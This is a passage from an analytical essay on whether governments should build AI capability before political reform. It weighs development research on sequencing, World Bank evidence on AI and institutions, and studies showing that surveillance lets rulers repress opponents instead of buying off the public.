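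Rivalry gives China a strong reason to build AI quickly. That justifies postponing political reform only if reform would slow AI down, and the United States took the lead in AI while its courts could overrule its president. The best reply is that changing political systems is the dangerous part. A country may spend years in turmoil, as the Soviet Union did before it collapsed in 1991, and rivals will use those years to gain ground. Bequelin writes that the Soviet collapse and the Party's own near-collapse in 1989 taught Chinese leaders to detect grievances before they became political challenges.

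### Order before participation

Huntington (1968) gives academic support to the fear of transition. In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, he challenged the belief that prosperity, stability and democracy arrive together. He thought how well a country was governed mattered more than whether it was a democracy. In his account, cities, schools and mass media make people more politically aware, so they demand more from the state. The parties, legislatures and courts that could turn those demands into decisions develop more slowly, so people riot or rebel, or the army takes over. An early election can make matters worse by strengthening disruptive groups before any organisation exists to contain them.

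Huntington's evidence came from the two decades after the Second World War, when successful coups took place in 17 of 20 Latin American countries. The Defense Department counted 34 insurgencies, revolts and conventional wars in 1958 and 57 in 1965. Huntington observed that Argentina and Venezuela were perhaps ten times richer per person than India but much less stable. He attributed the difference to India's Congress Party, which had organised political life there.

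Fukuyama (2011) explains in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy* how this became a development strategy known as the "authoritarian transition", in which a modernising dictatorship first provides order, law and growth, and democracy comes later. Zakaria, who studied under Huntington, defended an updated version in 2003.

Huntington's argument gives an AI-first government less support than it appears to. He blamed disorder on rapid economic and social change, and AI is likely to produce more of it. If software displaces a million clerks, they will want a way to press their claims. Using AI to issue permits faster raises state capacity, but it does not give those clerks a party or a legislature that can bargain over compensation. His theory therefore favours building political organisations early, and supports AI only where it helps to build them.

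Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, argue more narrowly that countries starting to move from dictatorship to electoral politics are especially prone to civil and international war. States that already had a working bureaucracy and the basis of a legal system have often democratised peacefully. They add that holding elections before building these institutions can also mobilise illiberal movements that block democracy for a long time.

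Berman (2007), in *How Democracy Was Born*, quotes a passage in which Mansfield and Snyder include the rule of law, organised parties and professional news media among the institutions they want in place before national elections. Establishing independent courts and a free press is itself political reform. Their argument therefore gives a government grounds for delaying national elections while it builds courts and lets newspapers work, but not for putting off elections, courts and a free press all together while it builds AI.

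Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy assistance, called this approach the "sequencing fallacy". In *How Democracies Emerge*, Carothers (2007) objects that autocrats are unlikely to build the institutions that are supposed to come first. Impartial judges, equality before the law and a civil service with its own authority all threaten a ruler directly. Wanting growth gives autocrats little more reason to build these institutions, because an economy can grow without much progress towards the rule of law. Carothers accepts that a state needs a monopoly of force and some minimal ability to function before it democratises, but he does not think it should wait for efficient and impartial institutions. He recommends starting with small steps, such as local elections and room for independent media and associations.

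Mansfield and Snyder answered in July 2007 by restating the risk of war. Carothers replied, according to the summary of his rejoinder in *The Debate on "Sequencing"* (2007), that they had misdescribed his position and not addressed his main point, which was that authoritarian rule is at odds with building a democratic state. He seems to be right about that. Showing that early elections are dangerous in weak states doesn't show that a ruler who avoids elections will use the time to build courts. The case for building AI capability first depends on both claims.

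Berman objects that very few democracies followed the path in which a capable, liberal state came first. Germany after 1871 came fairly close, with an efficient civil service operating under the rule of law and an elected parliament that could block important legislation but not remove the chancellor. But by 1914 most voters backed parties that wanted political liberalisation, the government was deadlocked, and some conservatives were willing to risk war to head off democracy. Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and finds that rulers' deliberate choices can explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. Taiwan and South Korea did build strength first and reform later, when governing parties agreed to elections they expected to win, but these cases look unusual.

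AI may also change the incentives that Carothers described. Rulers used to need capable officials to have a capable state, and capable officials can become a rival centre of power. Software that checks tax returns does not pose this risk, so a ruler may be more willing to build state capacity with AI than with an independent-minded civil service. But this capacity would be less useful to a later democracy, which needs officials who can refuse an unlawful order.

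### Speed

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in a 2024 Project Syndicate article that governments with few checks on their power have an advantage in AI. She writes that China and the UAE give companies easier access to personal data, enforce privacy and copyright laws loosely, and direct public money into the industry through sovereign wealth funds and state enterprises. UAE companies, for example, trained models on anonymised hospital records. The state is also a large customer, especially for surveillance. Zhang cites research by the economist David Yang and his co-authors, who found that Chinese AI companies with government contracts tended to be more innovative and commercially successful. She attributes this to the data that came with the contracts.

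Her main Emirati example is Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute that matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures in 2023. Many generations of models have come out since, so Falcon is better evidence that a small, rich monarchy can enter the field quickly than that it can stay near the front. The UAE also relies on American chips, and since late 2023 the US has required licences to export the most advanced ones there. The UAE's speed therefore depends partly on permission from a government with a very different political system.

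Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Chinese state has little commitment to strict rules because it makes AI policy and also invests in the industry, supplies it with data and buys its products. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required a security assessment before public launch, but regulators approved 11 companies' services about two weeks after the rules took effect, and more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that by then many companies only had to register with local offices. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to a user's AI-generated image, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

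Comparing China with the United States, Zhang found that American regulation was also fairly lenient, with no comprehensive AI law. The larger burden on American companies came from private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. When she wrote, no one had used China's recent AI laws to hold a company liable for an infringement. On her account, much of China's advantage over the United States thus exists because its courts are a weak check on companies. A government that strengthened its courts would probably lose some of that advantage, but its citizens would gain a way to obtain compensation.

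Public enthusiasm is a weaker part of the case. Zhang cites a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic countries about AI. In China, 78% of respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States. But India, which has competitive elections, came third with 71%. Fast growth or a young population could explain the pattern just as well as authoritarian government. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its samples in China and India over-represent educated city-dwellers.

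Zhang expects the advantage to be short-lived. Chinese companies must follow stricter rules when they expand abroad, and the copyright decision could bring a surge of lawsuits and discourage the human creators whose work companies need as training data. The 2023 rules exempted AI that companies use internally or sell to other businesses, and the security assessments focused on politically sensitive content. She warns that regulators could notice other dangers too late, leading to accidents or even disasters. Zhang (2023) adds that failing to protect citizens could reduce productivity in the long run, and that shielding large companies could stifle innovation.

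Chinese leniency is also unreliable. Zhang, as reported by The Decoder, describes a cycle in which regulators leave an industry alone, crack down suddenly and then relax again, as they did with Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, link the cycle in AI policy to how the leadership sees China's technological and economic position. Regulators have already tightened some rules since Zhang's 2024 paper. In April 2026 five agencies issued measures on AI companions that form lasting emotional relationships with users, which a blog at the University of Cologne describes as the first national regulation devoted to such services. An investor cannot count on a permissive rule if no court or legislature can stop the government from suddenly reversing it. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, sees benefits in the American system, where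 judges review regulation and states can experiment.

In her more recent work, she gives less credit to state control itself. Yang and Zhang, writing after the approval of the 15th Five-Year Plan, describe a government that sets direction, arranges pilot projects and coordinates standards while companies, most of them private, compete fiercely. As people use robotaxis and robots, the machines generate data that companies use to improve the next version. Zhang (2026), in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, adds that overproduction makes such machines cheap and so speeds up their spread. Yang and Zhang say that this model is not inherently superior and carries risks of bad investment and waste. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* objects that censorship and barriers between agencies reduce the quality of China's data and make it harder to share. An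 elected government could copy the pilot projects and common standards, but would find it harder to get the same access to personal data.

### Clinics, permits and public support

If software cuts the wait for a building permit from six weeks to two days, the applicant notices at once. She may never use a constitutional court, and a new one could take a decade to earn a reputation for independence. This is why performance legitimacy, or public support earned through results, appeals to governments that are investing in AI. Constitutions can change quickly, though. Kazakhstan's new one took effect less than ten months after Tokayev proposed a single-chamber parliament, while his AI strategy runs to 2029. Judges and legislators usually take longer to start refusing the executive.

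The best-known survey evidence comes from China. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel's *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020) draws on eight rounds of interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from about 86% to 93%, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level of government in the survey, rose from about 44% to 70%. Townships are closest to everyday services, so their rising ratings fit the idea that people respond to results. The gap between the two levels fits it less well, because people were most satisfied with the central government, which they dealt with least.

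People who fear punishment may not tell an interviewer what they think of the government. Researchers try to avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many apply to them. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, researchers estimate from the difference of 0.6 that 60% support the Party, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer.

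Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in a 2019 study of Chinese internet users and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick's *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) found support above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with lists. They regard 50–70% as a maximum, since some people may distrust even the list. Daniela Stockmann and colleagues argued in 2018 that respondents overstate their trust in the government, but they doubted that political fear was the reason and suggested that people may simply give the answer they think is proper.

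These results make the 93% figure close to useless as a measure of support. The rise in satisfaction with townships is more credible. In 2003 more than half of respondents did not say they were satisfied with their township, so many were evidently willing to withhold praise from local officials. If caution inflated the answers equally in both years, the 26-point increase would still be real. The 7-point increase for the central government is small enough that growing caution could explain all of it. Even the list experiments are consistent with majority support for the Party, though they don't show how much of that support comes from better services rather than propaganda or the lack of an alternative.

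China has reduced air pollution without political reform. Fukuyama suggested in 2011 that the country might be unable to solve its problems of corruption, pollution and injustice without making officials more accountable to the people below them. Between 2013 and 2021, average fine-particle pollution in China fell by roughly 40% after the central government set targets and punished officials who missed them. Corruption has been harder to reduce because both parties to a bribe want to hide it, whereas central leaders can measure pollution with sensors. In 2024 the Party was still punishing hundreds of thousands of people a year for corruption.

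Good results may also matter less to public support than the argument assumes. In The Democracy Paradox's *Tom Carothers Says We Misunderstand Democratic Backsliding* (2025), Carothers argues that democracies decline mainly because they fail to constrain power, and less because they fail to deliver results. His argument concerns elected governments, so it is only indirect evidence about China or the UAE. Support that depends on results can also fall when results get worse. In his foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book, Fukuyama points to Indonesia, where the financial crisis of 1997–98 destabilised Suharto's government after years of rising expectations.

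### What would have to be true

The first six premises are empirical, though the one about later reform is partly a forecast. If technology matters more than the constitution, countries that acquired advanced technology without strengthening checks on the executive should keep pace over several decades with similar countries that did both. The comparison has to include the countries that bought machinery and stagnated.

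The claim about rivalry holds only if AI is important and starting late puts a country at a serious disadvantage. That disadvantage may be smaller than governments think. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released in December 2024, reportedly performed about as well as leading American systems, and its developers let others download and build on it. If companies keep publishing strong models, a country that spends five years reforming its courts can adopt much of what it missed. Delay does more harm if the advantage lies in chips, skilled engineers or data from machines already in use, because a latecomer cannot download these.

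The argument about order holds only if every kind of early political reform, including stronger courts and a freer press, increases the risk of violence. The research on early elections does not establish this. AI would also have to help build institutions that can settle conflicts, or at least not create conflicts faster than existing institutions can handle them.

The advantage Zhang describes would have to come from the lack of checks itself, not from money, engineers or cheap electricity. Weak checks are not enough on their own, since many governments face few checks and have no significant AI industry. The advantage would also have to outweigh the accidents, sudden crackdowns and bad investments that she warns about.

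Performance legitimacy requires people to notice better services, credit the government for them and care about them enough to accept having little say in how they are governed. To test this, researchers could introduce an AI system in some districts before others and compare changes in support for the government, using list experiments as well as direct questions. Reform would remain possible later only if rulers gave up power after AI had made them stronger, or lost it in a way that left working institutions behind.

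The last premise is a value judgement. Evidence can show how many people an unchecked system wrongly detains or denies benefits, and how many get treatment sooner because the government moved quickly, but it cannot determine how many faster permits would justify one wrongful detention. The people wrongly detained are also unlikely to be the ones who got the faster permits.

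## The case that AI pays off only where institutions are reformed too

Many people who study development doubt that AI will work well if a government builds AI capability first and leaves reform for later. They regard AI and institutions as complements, so a court or a clinic gets more from the same software if it is already well run. The fullest version of this view is in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The Bank claims that weak institutions make the gains from AI smaller and slower and the harms greater, but not that AI pays off only where institutions are reformed. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword that even on the worst-case estimates, AI would raise potential growth in developing economies above its early-2020s average.

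### Analog complements

The World Bank made a similar argument about the internet in its 2016 report, *Digital Dividends*. Phones and internet access had spread quickly through poor countries, but growth and public services had improved much less than people had hoped. The Bank argued that digital technology needs three "analog complements": regulation that lets firms compete, workers with the right skills, and accountable institutions. Digital technology produces monopolies where firms can't compete and inequality where workers lack skills, and a government that answers to nobody can use the information it gains to control people.

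The 2016 team made an exception for routine services that are easy to monitor, such as cash transfers and licences, which digital tools could quickly improve even where institutions were weak. Teaching and medicine depend more on the judgement and effort of staff, so they need stronger institutions.

Deepak Mishra, who co-directed the 2016 report, advised the team behind the new one, but the new report gives accountability less prominence. The World Bank still lists strong institutions among the conditions in which AI works best, but the analog complements it now recommends to governments are mostly reliable electricity, broadband and basic literacy.

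The gaps in these basics are large. In Sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68% had no consistent internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read a simple text. By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank describes three ways for a country to benefit from AI. A country can adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages, data and working conditions, or advance the technology by building frontier models. Few can afford to build frontier models. Five American companies expect to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. The Bank expects most developing countries to gain the most from adapting existing tools.

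Google Health's trial in Thai clinics shows why adopting a tool may not be enough. Its software screened photographs for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it rejected more than 20% of the nurses' pictures because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in the training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics. When the software rejected a patient's pictures, nurses read the patient's written history instead and discharged those who seemed unlikely to have the disease. The Bank calls this a moving bottleneck, meaning that once software can read the images, lighting and internet connections limit what the clinic can do.

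AI also tends to help businesses more if they are already doing well. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but only businesses that were already performing well benefited. In China, the largest gains went to productive firms in regions with good digital infrastructure, finance and competitive markets.

This makes it harder to see AI as a rescue for poor countries. The World Bank's (2026) press release for the report quotes Gill as saying AI has thrown developing economies "a lifeline". According to the same document, the gains depend on governments closing gaps in "power, connectivity, skills, and institutional quality", where "power" means electricity. A government can lay a cable in a year or two, but courts and civil services usually take much longer to improve.

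The growth scenarios show the same problem. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, where the gain is three times as large in percentage points. In a related comparison of productivity gains, the Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap to wider adoption in advanced economies, which isn't the same as better institutions.

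The job figures are more favourable to poor countries. The Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. The Bank compared the tasks in each occupation with what AI can do, so these estimates measure potential, not what employers have done. Gill's foreword puts the share of rich-country jobs open to automation at more than a third, which is inconsistent with the 14.2%.

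"Small AI", the Bank's way of getting benefits before the foundations are in place, means cheap tools for narrow tasks that work with basic phones and poor connections. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI monsoon forecasts helped farmers who had relied little on government advice to decide what to plant and how much to spend.

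Tools like these partly substitute for institutions. Rori, a tutor that works by text message, is probably most useful to a child whose school has no good mathematics teacher. It relies on the phone network but does some of a school's work, so the claim that AI needs good institutions is too broad unless it specifies which ones.

### Evidence from public services

Kenya's courts are one of the World Bank's best examples of AI building on earlier reform. The judiciary introduced mediation in 2016 to reduce its backlog, and later moved the records to a digital platform. Finding a mediator could still take ten days. An algorithm now suggests one immediately, based on mediators' accreditation, availability and past results, and court officers make the final decision. It matches more than 10,000 cases a year with a pool of more than 1,500 mediators. The Bank projects that it will raise the share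 of cases resolved by up to 8% over time.

The algorithm would have had nothing to assign without the mediators and the records. But the example is a weak test of whether AI and institutions are complements, because nobody tried the same software in a badly run court. Most of the Bank's other public-service examples also lack such a comparison.

Two attempts to find poor households come closer, and they suggest that AI can be a substitute. During the pandemic, Togo had no full register of poor people, so researchers used phone records and satellite images to decide who should receive emergency cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by area. The Bank prints the figure as 421%, presumably because it omitted the dash.

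In Bangladesh, researchers compared two ways to choose recipients for a programme aimed at the poorest 21%. AI analysis of phone records identified 32% of the poor, while a survey of what households owned identified 52%. Random selection would have reached 21%. AI did help in Togo, where the alternative was crude, but the programmes differed in other ways too, so two cases can't settle the matter.

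The Bank's team found 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, but only 17 gave causal evidence of effects on health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources. In a Kenyan trial, a language model that gave feedback to health workers improved their records and made them follow guidelines more closely, but it did not significantly improve patients' health.

### Who gains power

The report's sixth chapter, *AI's Political Impact*, uses "institutions" in a more political sense that includes independent courts, privacy regulators and civil society. It examines how AI shifts power between countries, between governments and companies, between companies and individuals, and between states and citizens.

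Control of chips, data centres and cloud services gives some countries power over others. The Bank doubts that poor countries can escape dependence on foreign suppliers by building everything themselves, and prefers that they buy from several suppliers. Competition for investment also gives companies leverage over governments. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047.

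Governments also have favours to give. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in exchange for kickbacks, costing the state 140.8 billion rupiah (more than $8 million). The Bank credits the country's checks and balances with holding the officials to account.

Individuals usually have less leverage. In 2023 some Kenyan workers who labelled data for AI companies earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. The Bank blames the low pay partly on the small number of companies buying such work. It also finds that 73% of developing countries have data protection laws, compared with 98% of advanced economies, but that governments rarely enforce them.

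AI's effect on relations between states and citizens depends heavily on who controls it. Police can use traffic cameras to identify protesters, and people have little protection if no court or regulator can stop the police. In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to look for irregularities in public tenders and sends complaints to regulators and law enforcement. The Bank credits the project with helping to save billions of dollars since 2017, though this is hard to verify because nobody knows what the contracts would otherwise have cost.

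DOZORRO also depends on open tender records, campaigners who can criticise officials, and investigators willing to act. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament removed the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, then restored it nine days later after protests. Without that independence, the software could still have flagged suspicious tenders, but the government could have controlled the investigators more easily.

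### Spending on governance

If institutions determine how much a country gains from AI, a poor country's government should be wary of spending heavily on the technology itself. David Grigorian argues this in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Grigorian recommends that these governments adopt AI by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use the technology productively.

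Grigorian's argument is weaker for the UAE, which has the money for both AI and better governance, and for any government that can stop supporting failing firms, as South Korea's did. A minister who benefits from the current arrangement can also lose out from better governance.

*Artificial development*, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute in September 2026, focuses on this political difficulty. It criticises development agencies for treating political problems as technical ones because technical projects are easier to fund and measure. For example, an algorithm can predict which children will leave school, but it can't make a government care whether they do. The paper argues that reform sometimes means persuading powerful people to give up some of their power.

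The Lowy Institute's main example is Myanmar, where agencies hoped that Facebook would strengthen democracy. The country had weak institutions, little independent journalism and an army used to impunity, and Facebook became a means of spreading hatred against the Rohingya minority. This is good evidence that a technology can do great harm where nobody restrains those who misuse it, but weaker evidence that technology brings no benefits without political reform. The institute itself accepts that digital cash transfers reached more than a billion people during the pandemic.

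### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson explain why reform might have to be political. They compare the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and resist. The state becomes despotic if it is much stronger than society, and can't enforce laws or provide services if it is much weaker. The corridor lies between these extremes, where state and society each grow stronger by competing with the other. For example, a better tax office leads citizens to demand a say over spending, and citizens are more willing to let the office collect taxes when they can restrain it.

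On this theory, AI that strengthens only the state pushes a country towards despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson place China outside the corridor and expect its growth to run into limits, because innovation needs people who are free to experiment and to challenge those in charge. Bequelin places China inside it. The most charitable reading of his view is that the Party does some of what society would otherwise do, by detecting grievances and responding to them. But a government that responds to grievances by choice can stop responding, and citizens inside Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor would be able to punish it for that.

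China's record in AI partly supports each side. China accounts for 24% of the AI models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, second to the United States at 50%, the World Bank reports. Among models that ranked in the top ten for computing power at release, China's share falls to 4.7%. So a country outside the corridor can become a major producer of AI. China's smaller share of the largest models could reflect political limits on innovation, but American restrictions on chip exports are at least as plausible an explanation.

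### Markets before good institutions

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang gives the strongest reply to the view that good institutions must come first. In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), she traced how Chinese local governments built markets in the decades after 1978, when private property was insecure and the bureaucracy was far from professional. Some ordered officials in every department to find investors, often through friends and relatives, and gave those officials a share of the revenue. This brought in factories, though reformers elsewhere would have called it unprofessional or corrupt.

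Once a place had enough factories, its government could be more selective, and it replaced the mass search for investors with specialist agencies. By then, businesses wanted clearer rules and more secure property. In Ang's sequence, weak institutions help create markets, markets create demand for better institutions, and those institutions then sustain the markets.

A similar sequence is possible with AI. Kenya's judiciary learned from its platform's data that assigning cases by hand was causing bottlenecks, and only then worked with researchers on the algorithm. The technology exposed a weakness that the judiciary then fixed. Small AI works in much the same way, since it starts with the phones, records and staff a country already has.

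But China's institutions were weak only in some respects. Unlike many poor countries' governments, the Party could set targets, promote officials who met them and remove those who didn't. China's institutions also improved partly because businesses wanted better ones. If a government's first AI system helps the police watch its critics, the people who benefit have no obvious reason to want stronger courts.

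Ang also distinguishes bureaucratic reform from political reform. In her 2018 essay *Autocracy With Chinese Characteristics*, she argued that Deng and his successors reformed the bureaucracy to gain some accountability and competition without multiparty elections. She did not think bureaucratic reform could replace political reform forever.

### Political or administrative reform

Most of what the World Bank recommends is administrative. It wants governments to train staff, digitise records, test software before expanding its use and write contracts that let them change supplier. It suggests starting regulation with voluntary industry standards, partly because many poor countries have few regulators. The governments of China, the UAE and Kazakhstan could do nearly all of this without giving anyone new power to say no to them.

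The Bank's founding agreement forbids it to interfere in its members' political affairs, so its silence on elections is weak evidence of what its economists believe. Some of its advice does go further, such as limits on surveillance, which would count as political reform if an independent court or regulator could enforce them against a ministry. Grigorian's call for better governance could mean either kind of reform, but the Lowy Institute and Acemoglu and Robinson clearly mean a change in who can restrain whom.

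For ordinary services, the evidence mostly supports administrative reform and better infrastructure. Thai clinics needed better lighting and faster internet. An AI assistant at Singapore's tax authority saved taxpayers nearly 12,000 hours in 2024. That is a small saving for a whole country, but it required a competent tax office and did not require a change of government.

Corruption is different, because officials may not want anyone to act on what the software finds. In Brazil, AI models now help federal auditors choose which local governments to inspect. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied an earlier audit programme there that did not use AI. They found that publishing evidence of corruption before an election reduced mayors' votes, and that the effect was larger where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. This is close to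 a direct test of complements, since the same kind of audit had more effect where the media could spread the news to voters who could act on it.

Even with elections and accurate information, voters don't always punish poor performance. *AI's Political Impact* describes an experiment in Mexico in which researchers told voters how their local government had performed during the pandemic. Unfavourable figures on cases and deaths increased the incumbents' share of the vote. Voters punished poor performance only when the researchers added a short message against political polarisation.

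## The case that AI lets rulers avoid reform

If AI works better alongside good institutions, a ruler who wants the country to get the most from AI has a reason to reform. But many rulers care more about staying in office, and AI may act as a political substitute for reform by making it easier for them to stay in office without it.

### Reform as a concession

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, gave a similar reason for his own reform. Giving poor people money would have been cheaper, but they could not rely on it continuing, because elites could stop paying once conditions improved and the threat of unrest passed. The vote gave poor people a say in later taxes and spending, which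 made the elite's promise more credible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, uses the same commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions last.

The ruler's choice can be put as a simple rule. Let p be the chance of a successful revolt if the ruler refuses to reform, L what the ruler would lose in a revolt, and C what the ruler gives up by reforming. The ruler reforms when

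p × L > C.

Suppose a ruler would lose 100 in a revolt and 15 by reforming. If the chance of revolt is 0.2, the expected loss from revolt is 20 and the ruler reforms. If AI lowers the chance to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 10 and the ruler does not reform, although citizens may be just as unhappy. The decision changes only when the chance falls below 0.15, so AI that lowered it to 0.16 would make no difference. A ruler who already faced a chance of 0.1 would not have reformed anyway. AI therefore matters most as a substitute for reform where a government was close to conceding reform.

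The rule assumes that reform ends the threat completely. If reform only halved a 0.2 chance of revolt, it would save the ruler 10, and the ruler would refuse to reform even without AI. The rule also ignores how often threats recur. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers who face frequent threats can survive by paying people off, because everyone knows that the next threat will force them to pay again. Where threats are rare, people don't believe promises of future payments, and only reform will satisfy a crowd that gathers. So if AI makes revolts rare but still possible, a ruler whose surveillance fails could have to choose between reform and overthrow.

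The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, but also that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Treisman's finding that most democratisations were not deliberate is a bigger problem for the theory, which describes a deliberate choice. Rulers who misjudge the danger can lose power even with good surveillance.

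AI could also make revolt more likely. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are more willing to revolt when they have less to lose, as in a recession. Someone who has lost a job to software gives up no wages by spending the day at a protest. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that AI agents could speed up the loss of white-collar jobs and feed populist anger. If job losses pushed the chance of revolt from 0.1 back up to 0.16, the expected loss would be 16 and the ruler would reform after all.

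Opponents can use AI as well. Steve Feldstein, in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), calls AI a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists use to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. However, Rosie needs access to the claims, and an autocrat can keep such records secret.

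Anger about AI may not lead to reform. Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that this anger could instead bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. If AI makes control of the state more valuable, a ruler would lose more in a revolt but would also give up more by reforming. If both amounts doubled, the decision would stay the same. Surveillance could also make reform riskier for a ruler, because the next government would inherit the cameras and files and could use them against the last one.

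### Targeting opponents instead of buying off the public

A ruler who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to watch or placate many of them. In its last years the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. Page argues that AI could let a state monitor every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

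Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, predicts that surveillance leads rulers to arrest more people and spend less on the public. In Xu's theory, a protest needs radicals, who are most likely to organise it, and moderates, who supply the numbers. Citizens hide their views, so the ruler cannot identify the radicals and instead spends money on welfare and public services for everyone. This keeps the moderates at home, and the radicals cannot succeed alone. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone else content. Paying only the radicals would work badly, because their support costs more and either side could break the deal. The theory covers stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income.

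Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and added tools for monitoring websites. If a petitioner on a police blacklist books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

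About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed after 2005 in the two groups, using records from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the groups but assumes that their spending would have moved in parallel without the new system.

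Counties with finished systems spent 11.6% more on public security than this comparison would otherwise predict. The increase is 3.6% in a model that accounts for the previous year's spending, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county, and welfare spending about 31 million yuan lower. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly, while education showed no clear change. The total shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so Xu doubts that it came only from money being diverted to police budgets.

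To measure the effect on arrests, Xu studied the project's second phase, which brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The data came from a US commission's list of political prisoners and included 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017. A county with cameras arrested about 0.1 more activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties, so arrests nearly doubled, but from a very low base. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were unusually common. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

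The 11.6% estimate for security spending is uncertain. The data include only two years after 2005, and Xu identified the early prefectures from awards the ministry gave for excellent work. A police force ambitious enough to win an award might have increased its budget anyway. Unrest may also lead to surveillance, and a study that Page cites found that unrest increases local demand for facial recognition. But Xu found no link between past arrests and the choice of camera pilots, so this is less of a problem for the arrest figures.

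The study does not directly test whether surveillance prevents political reform. A Chinese county cannot introduce free national elections, so Xu measured a smaller concession, spending on the public. The first phase also relied mostly on databases and keyword searches. Modern AI would probably identify opponents better, but it would still make errors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that a system that misses fewer real threats also flags more harmless people.

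If Xu is right, the case for building AI capability first is weaker, because it depends on governments using AI to earn support through better clinics and quicker permits. A government whose police can find its opponents has less need for that support and less reason to pay for better clinics.

Surveillance may also work without arrests. Xu later found that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Because it is unintrusive, it can also expand without much resistance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that it makes people in China follow rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched. A ruler who relied on this effect might therefore need another way to keep people in line after a few years.

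### Loyal or competent subordinates

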